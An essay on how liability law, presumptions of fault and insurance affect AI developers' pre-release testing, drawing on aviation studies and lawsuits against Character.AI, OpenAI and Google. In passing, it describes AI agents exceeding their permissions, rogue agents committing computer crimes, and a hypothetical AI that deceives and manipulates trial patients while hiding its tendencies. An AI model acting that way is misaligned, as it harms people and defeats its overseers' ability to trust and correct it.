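The working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), uses a sample from a register of more than 210,000 planes. The sample contains 10,000 planes that had been in an accident between 1982 and 2003 and 10,000 that had not, weighted to match the real proportions. The Act immediately ended the right to sue for about 65% of planes. In a rough first comparison, accidents among older planes fell by 38% relative to younger ones. The published estimate is much smaller. Losing the right to sue reduced the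 probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok. If 10 in every 1,000 planes have an accident each year, that reduction means between one and two fewer planes in accidents.

Owners flew exempt planes less often, and less often at night. They also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. It is a little surprising that the right to sue mattered at all to people whose own lives were at risk.

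This is good evidence that users take more care when the law protects the manufacturer. It doesn't show that removing manufacturers' liability is safe, because the method holds the design constant. The Act also left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years. Later claims have only a small effect on design decisions, because at an interest rate of 7%, a dollar of damages 19 years from now is worth about 28 cents today.

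The nearest AI equivalent is an old model that customers run on their own computers and the developer can no longer change. The developer of a hosted model still controls its design, so protecting the developer from liability could make it less careful as well as making its customers more careful. The flight results also depend on the pilot being on board. If the law protected the developer and the bakery also escaped liability, neither would have a reason to be more careful. The wholesaler would bear the loss, though it can do very little to control another company's agent.

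High liability costs may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping new planes off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new small planes by 90%. People kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Recession and high interest rates probably account for part of the lost sales, so liability may have had a smaller effect than the paper found.

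The same thing could happen with AI if liability delays a safer model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to exceed its permissions, so delaying its release would have left customers using a riskier agent.

### Liability costs and research spending

Devices, medicines, cars and planes are all unusual products, so it helps to look at manufacturing as a whole. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing companies with different expected liability costs. At low to moderate costs, companies facing more liability did more product research and introduced more new products. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. At very high costs, the effect became negative. Piper's premium alone came to 40% of its sales, so it was presumably well past the point where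 the effect turned negative.

The earlier example with three levels of testing produces a similar pattern. If the release is worth $40 million to the developer, its testing depends on the chance that claimants collect:

| Claimants' chance of collecting | What the developer does | Spending on tests ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20% | Releases without testing | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | Basic testing | 10 |
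| 50% to 75% | Thorough testing | 25 |
| Above 75% | Withholds the model | 0 |

A presumption can therefore lead one company to test more and another to stop a release, depending on how much liability each already faces. It would take more liability to stop the release of a more profitable model.

Viscusi and Moore found that liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on how to make them, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid injuring people. But research spending is not the same as testing. Companies that develop unfamiliar products may also do more research and face more claims, which would produce a link even if liability had no effect on research.

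The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, a later review by Viscusi, warns that a new product can be safer overall and still pose a new kind of risk, and that courts find such products harder to judge than familiar ones. For example, an AI agent might make fewer mistakes than an office clerk but also make some that few clerks would, such as switching off the neighbour's cooling.

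### The "Uneasy Case" debate

Polinsky and Shavell used much of this evidence to argue that product liability may not be worth its cost for many widely sold products. They count as a benefit only the safety that liability adds to what companies would provide anyway. Customers stop buying products that seem dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after poisoned capsules killed seven people in 1982, and Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports of cars accelerating by themselves. Customers also pay more for safe products, such as Volvos, and regulators watch popular products most closely. Liability therefore adds little safety, and its legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

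They point out that studies of cars, small planes and whooping cough vaccines found no measurable gain in safety as litigation grew. In general aviation, the cost of claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, while the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. (A rate that has already fallen a long way has less room to fall, so the slowdown proves little.)

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that a lack of proof from a handful of rough studies is a poor reason to abandon a body of law. They also argue that the three pressures depend on each other. A lawsuit may uncover the facts that newspapers report and regulators act on, so customers and regulators might do less without it. Markets can also be slow. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. And if liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that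 could equally be a reason to cut regulation. They also defend liability on grounds of justice, whether or not it leads to more testing, because people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, replied that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics had cited no study showing that liability reduced accident rates.

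Perhaps the best point in Goldberg and Zipursky's reply is that the studies compared strict liability with negligence. None compared liability with no liability, so they can't show that products would be as safe without it. But this makes the studies more relevant to presumptions, which are also a step from ordinary liability towards a stricter kind. Researchers who have studied such a step in cars, planes and vaccines have not found safer products.

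### Victims who are not customers

Polinsky and Shavell consider the argument for liability stronger when a company harms people who aren't its customers, because it doesn't expect to lose sales. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Congress took a similar view when it let people on the ground keep suing the makers of old planes.

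Their reasoning gives different answers for different victims of AI:

| Victim | Does the victim choose the product? | Must a regulator approve it first? | What liability could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner-pilot of a small plane | Yes | Yes | Little |
| A companion chatbot's user | Yes | No | More, especially if the harm is slow or hidden |
| A pedestrian hit by a car on Autopilot | No | No, in the United States | A lot |
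| The flower wholesaler | No | No | A lot |

The disappointing results for cars, planes and vaccines mostly involve strictly regulated products that put their own customers at risk, so they are weak evidence of what a presumption would do in the wholesaler's case. They are more relevant to chatbot users, who can switch to a rival, although a user whose depression slowly deepens may never connect it with the chatbot.

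Making customers such as the bakery liable to strangers could restore some market pressure, as it seems to with doctors who buy medical devices. But a small business is unlikely to read a hundred-page system card.

Litigation costs are still a reason to avoid a presumption that is too weak to change testing. Suppose that legal expenses add a dollar for every dollar of damages. In the earlier example, raising the claimants' chance of collecting from 25% to 80% moves the developer from basic to thorough testing, provided the release is valuable enough to go ahead. Because thorough testing reduces harm, expected damages rise only from $12.5 million to $16 million. Legal expenses therefore rise by $3.5 million, while the combined cost of tests and harm falls by $15 million. Raising the chance from 25% to only 45% adds $10 million in legal expenses without changing the testing.

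## Why damages may not reach the testing decision at AI companies

A liability presumption directly improves only the claimant's chance of winning. For damages to increase a testing budget, the developer must also be able to pay them, the claim must reach the developer and not just its customer, and the payment must matter to a company that is racing to launch before its rivals.

### Harm greater than the company can pay

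A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this weakens deterrence because someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion, so its incentive to prevent the accident is a tenth of what it should be.

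That calculation already assumes that claimants always win. If they would win half the time under ordinary rules, a presumption that made them certain to win would raise the incentive from a twentieth to a tenth, the most that any rule about proof could achieve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*), but after an accident this large, bankruptcy would already shield a company from damages it couldn't pay.

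The developer also has no financial reason to make the accident less severe. An emergency shut-off that reduced the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would be worth $4 billion to society on average, but the developer would lose $50 billion either way.

Small accidents don't have this problem, since any frontier developer can pay a $200,000 claim for dead flowers. A test that prevents $5 million of ordinary losses could save the developer $5 million in damages, while one that prevents $5 million of expected catastrophic harm would save it only $0.5 million. Liability therefore pushes developers towards testing for ordinary accidents, and a stronger presumption would push them further that way.

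Shavell found that the problem is less serious under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $400 million testing programme would halve the chance of the catastrophe, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the programme would cut the developer's expected damages by only $250 million, so the developer wouldn't run it. Under negligence, a developer that ran the programme would owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened. The programme would then save the developer the full $500 million in expected damages, so the developer would run it.

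A presumption of fault keeps this advantage if developers can rebut it with good test records. For the largest harms, it could therefore encourage more testing than a strict liability rule like the one in the draft CLAIM Act. But a developer that could pay only $30 billion would skip the programme under either rule. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) also found that negligence can lead to less care than strict liability in more realistic versions of the model.

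Shavell's possible remedies include minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Each has drawbacks. A $500 billion minimum, for example, would exclude developers that could easily pay for the expected harm of $5 billion.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He wants courts to make up for this by collecting extra damages in cases about smaller accidents.

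In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates patients into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The accident shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals. A system better at hiding this might have waited until it could do far more damage. Weil would award the patients ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

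In the example above, a catastrophe would leave $450 billion unpaid, or $4.5 billion on average. The punitive damages needed to make up for this depend on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Near misses to expect from this model | Punitive damages needed in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | $450 million |
| 100 | 1 | $4.5 billion |
| 10 | 0.1 | $45 billion |
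| 2 | 0.02 | $225 billion |

The developer couldn't pay the last of these. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if near misses are rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release, as the FDA approves drugs.

A presumption would be more useful in near-miss cases than in a case over the catastrophe itself. If claimants won only a quarter of near-miss cases, each award would have to be four times as large as if they won them all. With 10 near misses per catastrophe, each award would be $180 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. A presumption that let claimants win nearly every case would keep the awards small enough for the developer to pay.

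One objection is that developers might eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a developer could train its agents never to touch a stray password in an office, and learn nothing about what they would do with control of a power grid. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This makes sense, but the court would have to answer another difficult technical question.

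The court would also have to estimate the chance of a harm that never happened. Its best evidence might be the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities, so the developer would have a new reason not to run them. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better ways of estimating these risks, but these would help only if someone other than the developer could apply them.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. A $450 million award over $200,000 worth of flowers would be 2,250 times the ordinary damages. Legislation might make large awards easier to defend, but it couldn't remove a constitutional limit.

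### What insurers could do

Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit years from now into a yearly premium that is lower for developers that test well. But a company that can't pay for the worst accident has little reason to buy full insurance. In the example, full cover would cost at least $5 billion and save the developer an expected $0.5 billion, so the law would have to require it. Weil's proposals include insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

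Whether compulsory insurance improves testing depends on what the insurer can see. The table shows what the developer expects to pay with and without the $400 million testing programme, in millions of dollars and leaving out the cost of the programme:

| Arrangement | Without the programme | With it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, no insurance | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Negligence, no insurance | 500 | 0 | 500 |
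| Strict liability, full insurance, insurer can judge the tests | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Strict liability, full insurance, insurer can't judge them | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the insurer can judge the developer's tests, the developer saves as much by testing as society gains. If it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the developer tests, and insurance removes even the weak incentive to test that the developer had before.

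A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies did much less environmental damage afterwards. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules less often, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. Shavell's theory predicts this, because small companies had been the least able to pay for damage. But part of the improvement came from small drillers producing less and the worst ones closing. Insurers also had years of drilling records, and no such record exists for a new AI model.

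So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use them. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

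These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as the bakery. Developers can't buy nearly enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, and specialist AI insurers offer customers at most $25 million to $50 million. Insurers can spread the cost of fires because most buildings don't burn down at the same time, but one fault in a widely used model could produce 10,000 claims at once.

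A $300 million limit also restricts how much an insurer can lower premiums to reward testing. If thorough testing cut the annual chance of a full payout from 5% to 1%, a fair premium would fall by $12 million. In the earlier example with three levels of testing, thorough testing costs $15 million more than basic testing, so the lower premium wouldn't cover the extra cost by itself.

Some insurers do look at safety. Munich Re has tested an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they manage AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers can learn about AI risks fairly cheaply by attacking a system themselves. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also cites nuclear power, where insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor years.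 That was roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. However, insurers can't test models they can't access, and developers restrict access to some of their most capable models.

Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Allen cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that concluded cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Trout adds that after some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could be evidence of negligence.

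If developers can rebut a presumption with test records, an insurer might also find it cheaper to pay for better records than for better tests. Trout prefers liability without proof of negligence for certain catastrophes, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm. That preference conflicts with Shavell's finding that a negligence rule works better when companies can't pay the damages, unless the law also requires enough insurance.

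Trout proposes that AI companies set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members would have good reason to check each other's testing because they would all pay for a catastrophe. According to Allen, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less concerned and expect an ordinary insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. The cyber market took about 20 years to develop.

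### Misuse, open weights and contracts

If a hacker steals someone's bank password and empties the account, the victim may never learn that the hacker used AI. A liability presumption can't help the victim until they have identified a developer to sue.

Even then, the developer can blame the hacker who misused its model. American courts often excuse a defendant that couldn't have foreseen someone else's misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this defense will often fail, because experts and the developers themselves have warned about misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over even foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and a presumption of defect doesn't resolve that concern.

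Negligence law may also require too little of developers. Weil argues that a developer that ran all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses its model's safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. A presumption of fault wouldn't change this, because the developer could rebut it by showing that it did what other developers do.

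Harm is even harder to trace to a model with open weights, because anyone can download, alter and run it, and the developer has no record of what users do with their copies. Weil thinks the original developer could still be liable for harm caused by an altered copy. A presumption of causation would help claimants by making the developer prove that the user's changes caused the harm, though neither side may be able to find the altered copy.

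Some effects of a release are too indirect for any presumption to make the developer liable. Weil suggests that when Meta released Llama 3.1 with open weights, it may have helped other developers catch up and so pushed the leaders to release products more hastily. If one of those products hurt someone, the victim couldn't plausibly sue Meta.

Contracts can also keep the cost from reaching the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to Allen. If the bakery pays $6,000 a year for its agent under such terms and the flower wholesaler wins $200,000 from the bakery, the bakery could recover at most $6,000 from the developer, or 3% of the loss. A contract could even make the bakery reimburse the developer for any claim by the wholesaler.

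Large customers accept similar terms because they have only a few frontier developers to choose from. Developers do protect business customers against intellectual property claims, presumably because many wouldn't buy without that protection. The bakery has much less reason to bargain on behalf of the wholesaler next door.

The oil industry illustrates the risk of passing liability to weaker businesses. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies were especially likely to transfer low-revenue wells to businesses with less revenue, and that transferred wells were less likely to end up safely plugged. Something similar could happen if small companies that deploy AI take on risks they can neither test for nor pay for.

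A presumption does help the wholesaler, which never agreed to the developer's terms and so can sue the developer directly. The presumption makes that claim easier to win. But the wholesaler may still sue only the bakery, which is next door and obviously involved.

### Damages that come after the race

The jury's verdict against Tesla came six years after the crash. At an interest rate of 7%, paying $100 million in damages six years from now is equivalent to paying about $67 million today. For a start-up whose investors expect a return of 30% a year, it is equivalent to paying about $21 million today. The financial gains from launching ahead of rivals, by contrast, begin immediately.

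Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a long lawsuit can itself make a company more careful. A presumption might also lead to earlier settlements, because the developer would have less hope of winning. But it wouldn't reduce the profit from launching first.

Liability also leaves the release decision to the developer, which may misjudge the risk. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model worth $50 million to them, and each model's true expected damages are $60 million. The developers estimate those damages at $40 million, $55 million, $60 million, $65 million and $80 million. Four hold their models back, and the one that most underestimates the damages releases its model. Economists call this the winner's curse. If a presumption raised all five estimates by a fifth, the lowest would be $48 million, still less than the model is worth, so that developer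 would still release it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a strong reason for regulation that requires every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk. If the rule also applies to rivals, a developer that spends an extra month on tests doesn't fall behind.

### Liability and regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability for frontier AI if they had to pick one. They see liability as a stopgap until there are good rules and a supplement afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But courts sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair, and nobody may be able to sue over some harms, such as election interference.

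Weil would make liability the main tool. He thinks a regulator can't write adequate rules because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and that developers that must pay for harm have the best reason to use what they know. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he wrote that the law still needs three changes before liability can work this way.

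Who has the stronger case depends partly on the type of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more persuasive about catastrophes that a developer could never pay for, and Weil is more persuasive about ordinary losses that a regulator would probably overlook.

People who work on AI safety also disagree about strict liability. Its critics say it is unfair to hold a developer liable when it took every known precaution and nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They also think the comparison with dynamite is weak, because everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous. And they think governments competing over AI are unlikely to adopt strict liability. Some would keep liability based on fault but make the developer prove it was not at fault, which amounts to a strong presumption of fault.

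Supporters of strict liability reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and that leaving it with the victim is no fairer. Claims as small as the one for the couple's wedding flowers are hardly worth bringing if fault is in dispute, so without strict liability there is often no liability in practice.

The Montreal Convention, which covers international air travel, combines strict liability with a presumption of negligence. An airline is strictly liable for up to about $200,000 in damages for a passenger's injuries in an accident. It can avoid paying anything above that by proving that it wasn't negligent. A similar rule for AI would make small claims much cheaper to bring, while in large cases a developer could still use its test records to show that it had been careful.

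## What AI companies have done when sued

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers respond to lawsuits, because the main cases have either settled or are still waiting for a decision. The evidence begins in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over her son's death. Most of the main cases concern people who used a chatbot themselves, unlike the flower wholesaler.

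### Garcia v Character Technologies

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, most of which other users create. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with some of them. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Dupré (2026) reports that Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The founders had built chatbots at Google, and Garcia alleged that they left to release technology that Google considered too risky to launch. Her allegation is more about the decision to release than about which tests the company ran.

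In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A model's tendency to encourage users to depend on it is harder to classify, and that is the kind of fault testing might reveal. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component.

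Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). Other developers therefore did not learn how much the claim cost or whether a court would have found the company's testing inadequate.

| Date | In court | At Character.AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By October 2024 | | Shows a suicide hotline to users who mention self-harm |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | On the same day, announces changes to its models for under-18s and a reminder after an hour's use |
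| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Three days later, announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | The judge lets Garcia's case proceed | |
| October 2025 | More families have sued | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, and age checks |
| January 2026 | The company agrees to settle | |
| October 2026 | | Files for bankruptcy |

Nearly all of these are changes to a product already on the market. The separate model for teenagers comes closest to a change in what a company releases, but a company can release a more cautious model without testing it more.

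Character.AI's largest change was ending open-ended chat for teens, a clear case of partial withholding. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the change would take effect by November 25. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said it was the only time in 30 years of litigation that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A critic quoted in Dupré's *Scratch That* called such changes minimal. The Kentucky Attorney General later complained that minors could still use other features, including one that let them set up romantic scenarios between bots.

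It is unclear how much of this the lawsuits caused. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from chatbot companies, bereaved parents testified in the Senate, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators introduced a bill to bar minors from using them. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators, according to MLex (2025). Garcia's suit had been running for a year by then. The company also promised to fund an independent safety laboratory, which might have eventually improved testing.

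Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a year later. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The operational problems alone look sufficient to explain the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing power from January to August, or about $7 million a month, and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. The company also told the court that high development costs had caused its failure, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

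The bankruptcy still shows the risk of relying on damages. Character.AI has more than $50 million in debt, and families with unpaid claims will have to compete with its other creditors unless they can recover money from Google. State attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer might therefore have to accept safety conditions that a damages award could not now impose.

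### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on August 26. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week so that it could launch ahead of Google. They also allege that OpenAI used single prompts to test how the model handles self-harm, although people like Adam talk to it for months.

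The second allegation matters because single-prompt tests can make a model look safer than it is. A model that responds safely to 99.9% of messages about self-harm would look excellent in such a test. But over 1,000 such messages, it would have a 63% chance of giving at least one unsafe response, if each response is independent. The risk may be higher in long conversations. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

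Fortune reports that OpenAI denies its product was responsible for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Even if ChatGPT did so, that doesn't show whether the testing was adequate, since a model can respond well 100 times and badly a few times.

Families' claims against OpenAI in San Francisco were still undecided on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). One of the newest is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed it, accuses OpenAI of negligence, so a court that reaches the merits will probably have to consider what care OpenAI took before release.

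OpenAI announced more changes to its testing than Character.AI did, but the order in which they came is awkward for anyone who wants to credit the lawsuit:

| Date | OpenAI's change | Before or after the Raines sued | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Says that problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattering users, can block a launch | Before | Pre-release testing |
| July and August 2025 | Reports results on harder safety tests that include longer conversations | Before | Pre-release testing |
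| September 2025 | Introduces parental controls | After | The product on sale |
| October 2025 | Updates its main model to respond better to users in distress | After | The product on sale |
| October 2025 | Adds emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models | After | Pre-release testing |
| February 2026 | Withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, citing low use | After | The product on sale |

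OpenAI's new standard tests of October 2025 are the best example here of a developer expanding its pre-release testing after a lawsuit, and their subject closely matches that of the claims. However, OpenAI might have added them without the lawsuit. On August 4, three weeks before the Raines sued, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependence. That autumn it was also under pressure from the same regulators and legislators as Character.AI.

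The earlier changes don't rule out an effect of liability either. The change of May 2025 followed public complaints about an update that flattered users, but Garcia had sued another company seven months earlier, and that suit could also have influenced OpenAI. Such an influence would be very hard to detect from a timeline.

One of OpenAI's disclosures also counts against the fear that companies will stop looking for signs of harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It measured and published this while the Raines were suing it, even though the figure would be very useful to a claimant's lawyer.

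### The state lawsuits of October 2026

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. These are probably the year's most important cases on pre-deployment testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice, and computer crimes by rogue agents. Iowa also brought a separate count, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, about how OpenAI tests its autonomous agents.

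The states' main charge, though, is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. The company can reduce its exposure to that charge by testing more, so that the claims become true, or by claiming less, which is much cheaper.

No court has decided these cases, and they are too recent for AI companies to have done much in response. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra 34 days later.

In November four nonprofit groups sued five frontier developers under California's law on unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, among them an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and argues that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems. The groups want an injunction, not damages. If they won, a judge could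 restrict what the developers do without having to calculate the harm in dollars, so the usual weighing of testing costs against expected damages would hardly matter. But winning is far from certain, because a private claimant under this law must have lost money or property, which may be difficult for an advocacy group to show.

Developers also dispute whether they owe the injured person any duty. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Duty is a question of law, so a presumption about the facts would not help the woman establish it. If courts accept OpenAI's argument, developers will have less reason to test for this kind of misuse, even if defects become easier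 to prove.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The clearest loss for a developer so far came from Germany. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the written answers shown above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently because the model had mixed them up with other companies. The publishers sent Google a warning letter and got no adequate answer. The Regional Court of Munich then issued a temporary injunction against the false claims (case 26 O 869/26), and Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

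The court treated the answers as Google's own statements, because the model had composed them and none of the linked pages contained the connection. It also rejected the argument that users could check the sources themselves. The publishers didn't need a presumption, since anyone could read the false statements on the screen. Under German law they didn't have to prove carelessness to get an injunction, so the outcome didn't depend on how Google had tested the system.

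Google's documented response is the appeal and a statement that it invests deeply in quality so that the overwhelming majority of answers are accurate. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) hopes that rulings like this will force Google to make such errors extremely rare. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews, which he calculates as 16,000 wrong answers a second by assuming that every search produces an AI Overview. Techdirt suggests that Google might instead remove the feature in Germany. Google could also comply without new tests, because the injunction requires it only to stop making false claims about two publishers, and it could do that by blocking AI answers to searches for their names. Developers would have more reason to test generally if they expected thousands of such orders.

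The new EU presumptions played no part in the case. They have not yet taken effect, so no court has applied them to an AI developer. Even once in effect, the new product liability rules would not cover damage to a publisher's reputation.

### What companies tell investors and what staff have said

Companies that want to sell shares in the United States have to disclose their risks, and Anthropic filed its disclosure in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that this could lead to safety incidents, intervention by regulators or damage to its reputation. That warning doesn't mention lawsuits, though other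 risk factors may. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic warned investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This directly supports the idea that developers weigh the time lost to testing as well as its price, so a liability presumption has to outweigh both to increase testing.

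However, risk factors are weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. Lawyers write them broadly because shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to mention. If anything, those 93 pages show how readily companies produce documents when they could be sued. Plaintiffs can also use risk factors against the company. Two days after Anthropic amended the filing in November, Irreplaceable Education Fund quoted the filing's warning about uninsurable losses in the complaint against the five developers.

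Staff have mostly talked about deadlines when discussing safety testing. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet its launch date. The Raines' allegation refers to this episode. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, six months after Garcia sued Character.AI, the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's models had been given days to do so, while testers of an earlier model had been given months. They attributed the shorter time to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and a week of automated tests can indeed cover more than a month of manual ones.

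Anthropic links its pre-deployment testing to voluntary commitments, including those that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This is some evidence that developers test for reasons other than liability, but a company listing its voluntary commitments would be unlikely to mention fear of lawsuits even if that were also a reason.
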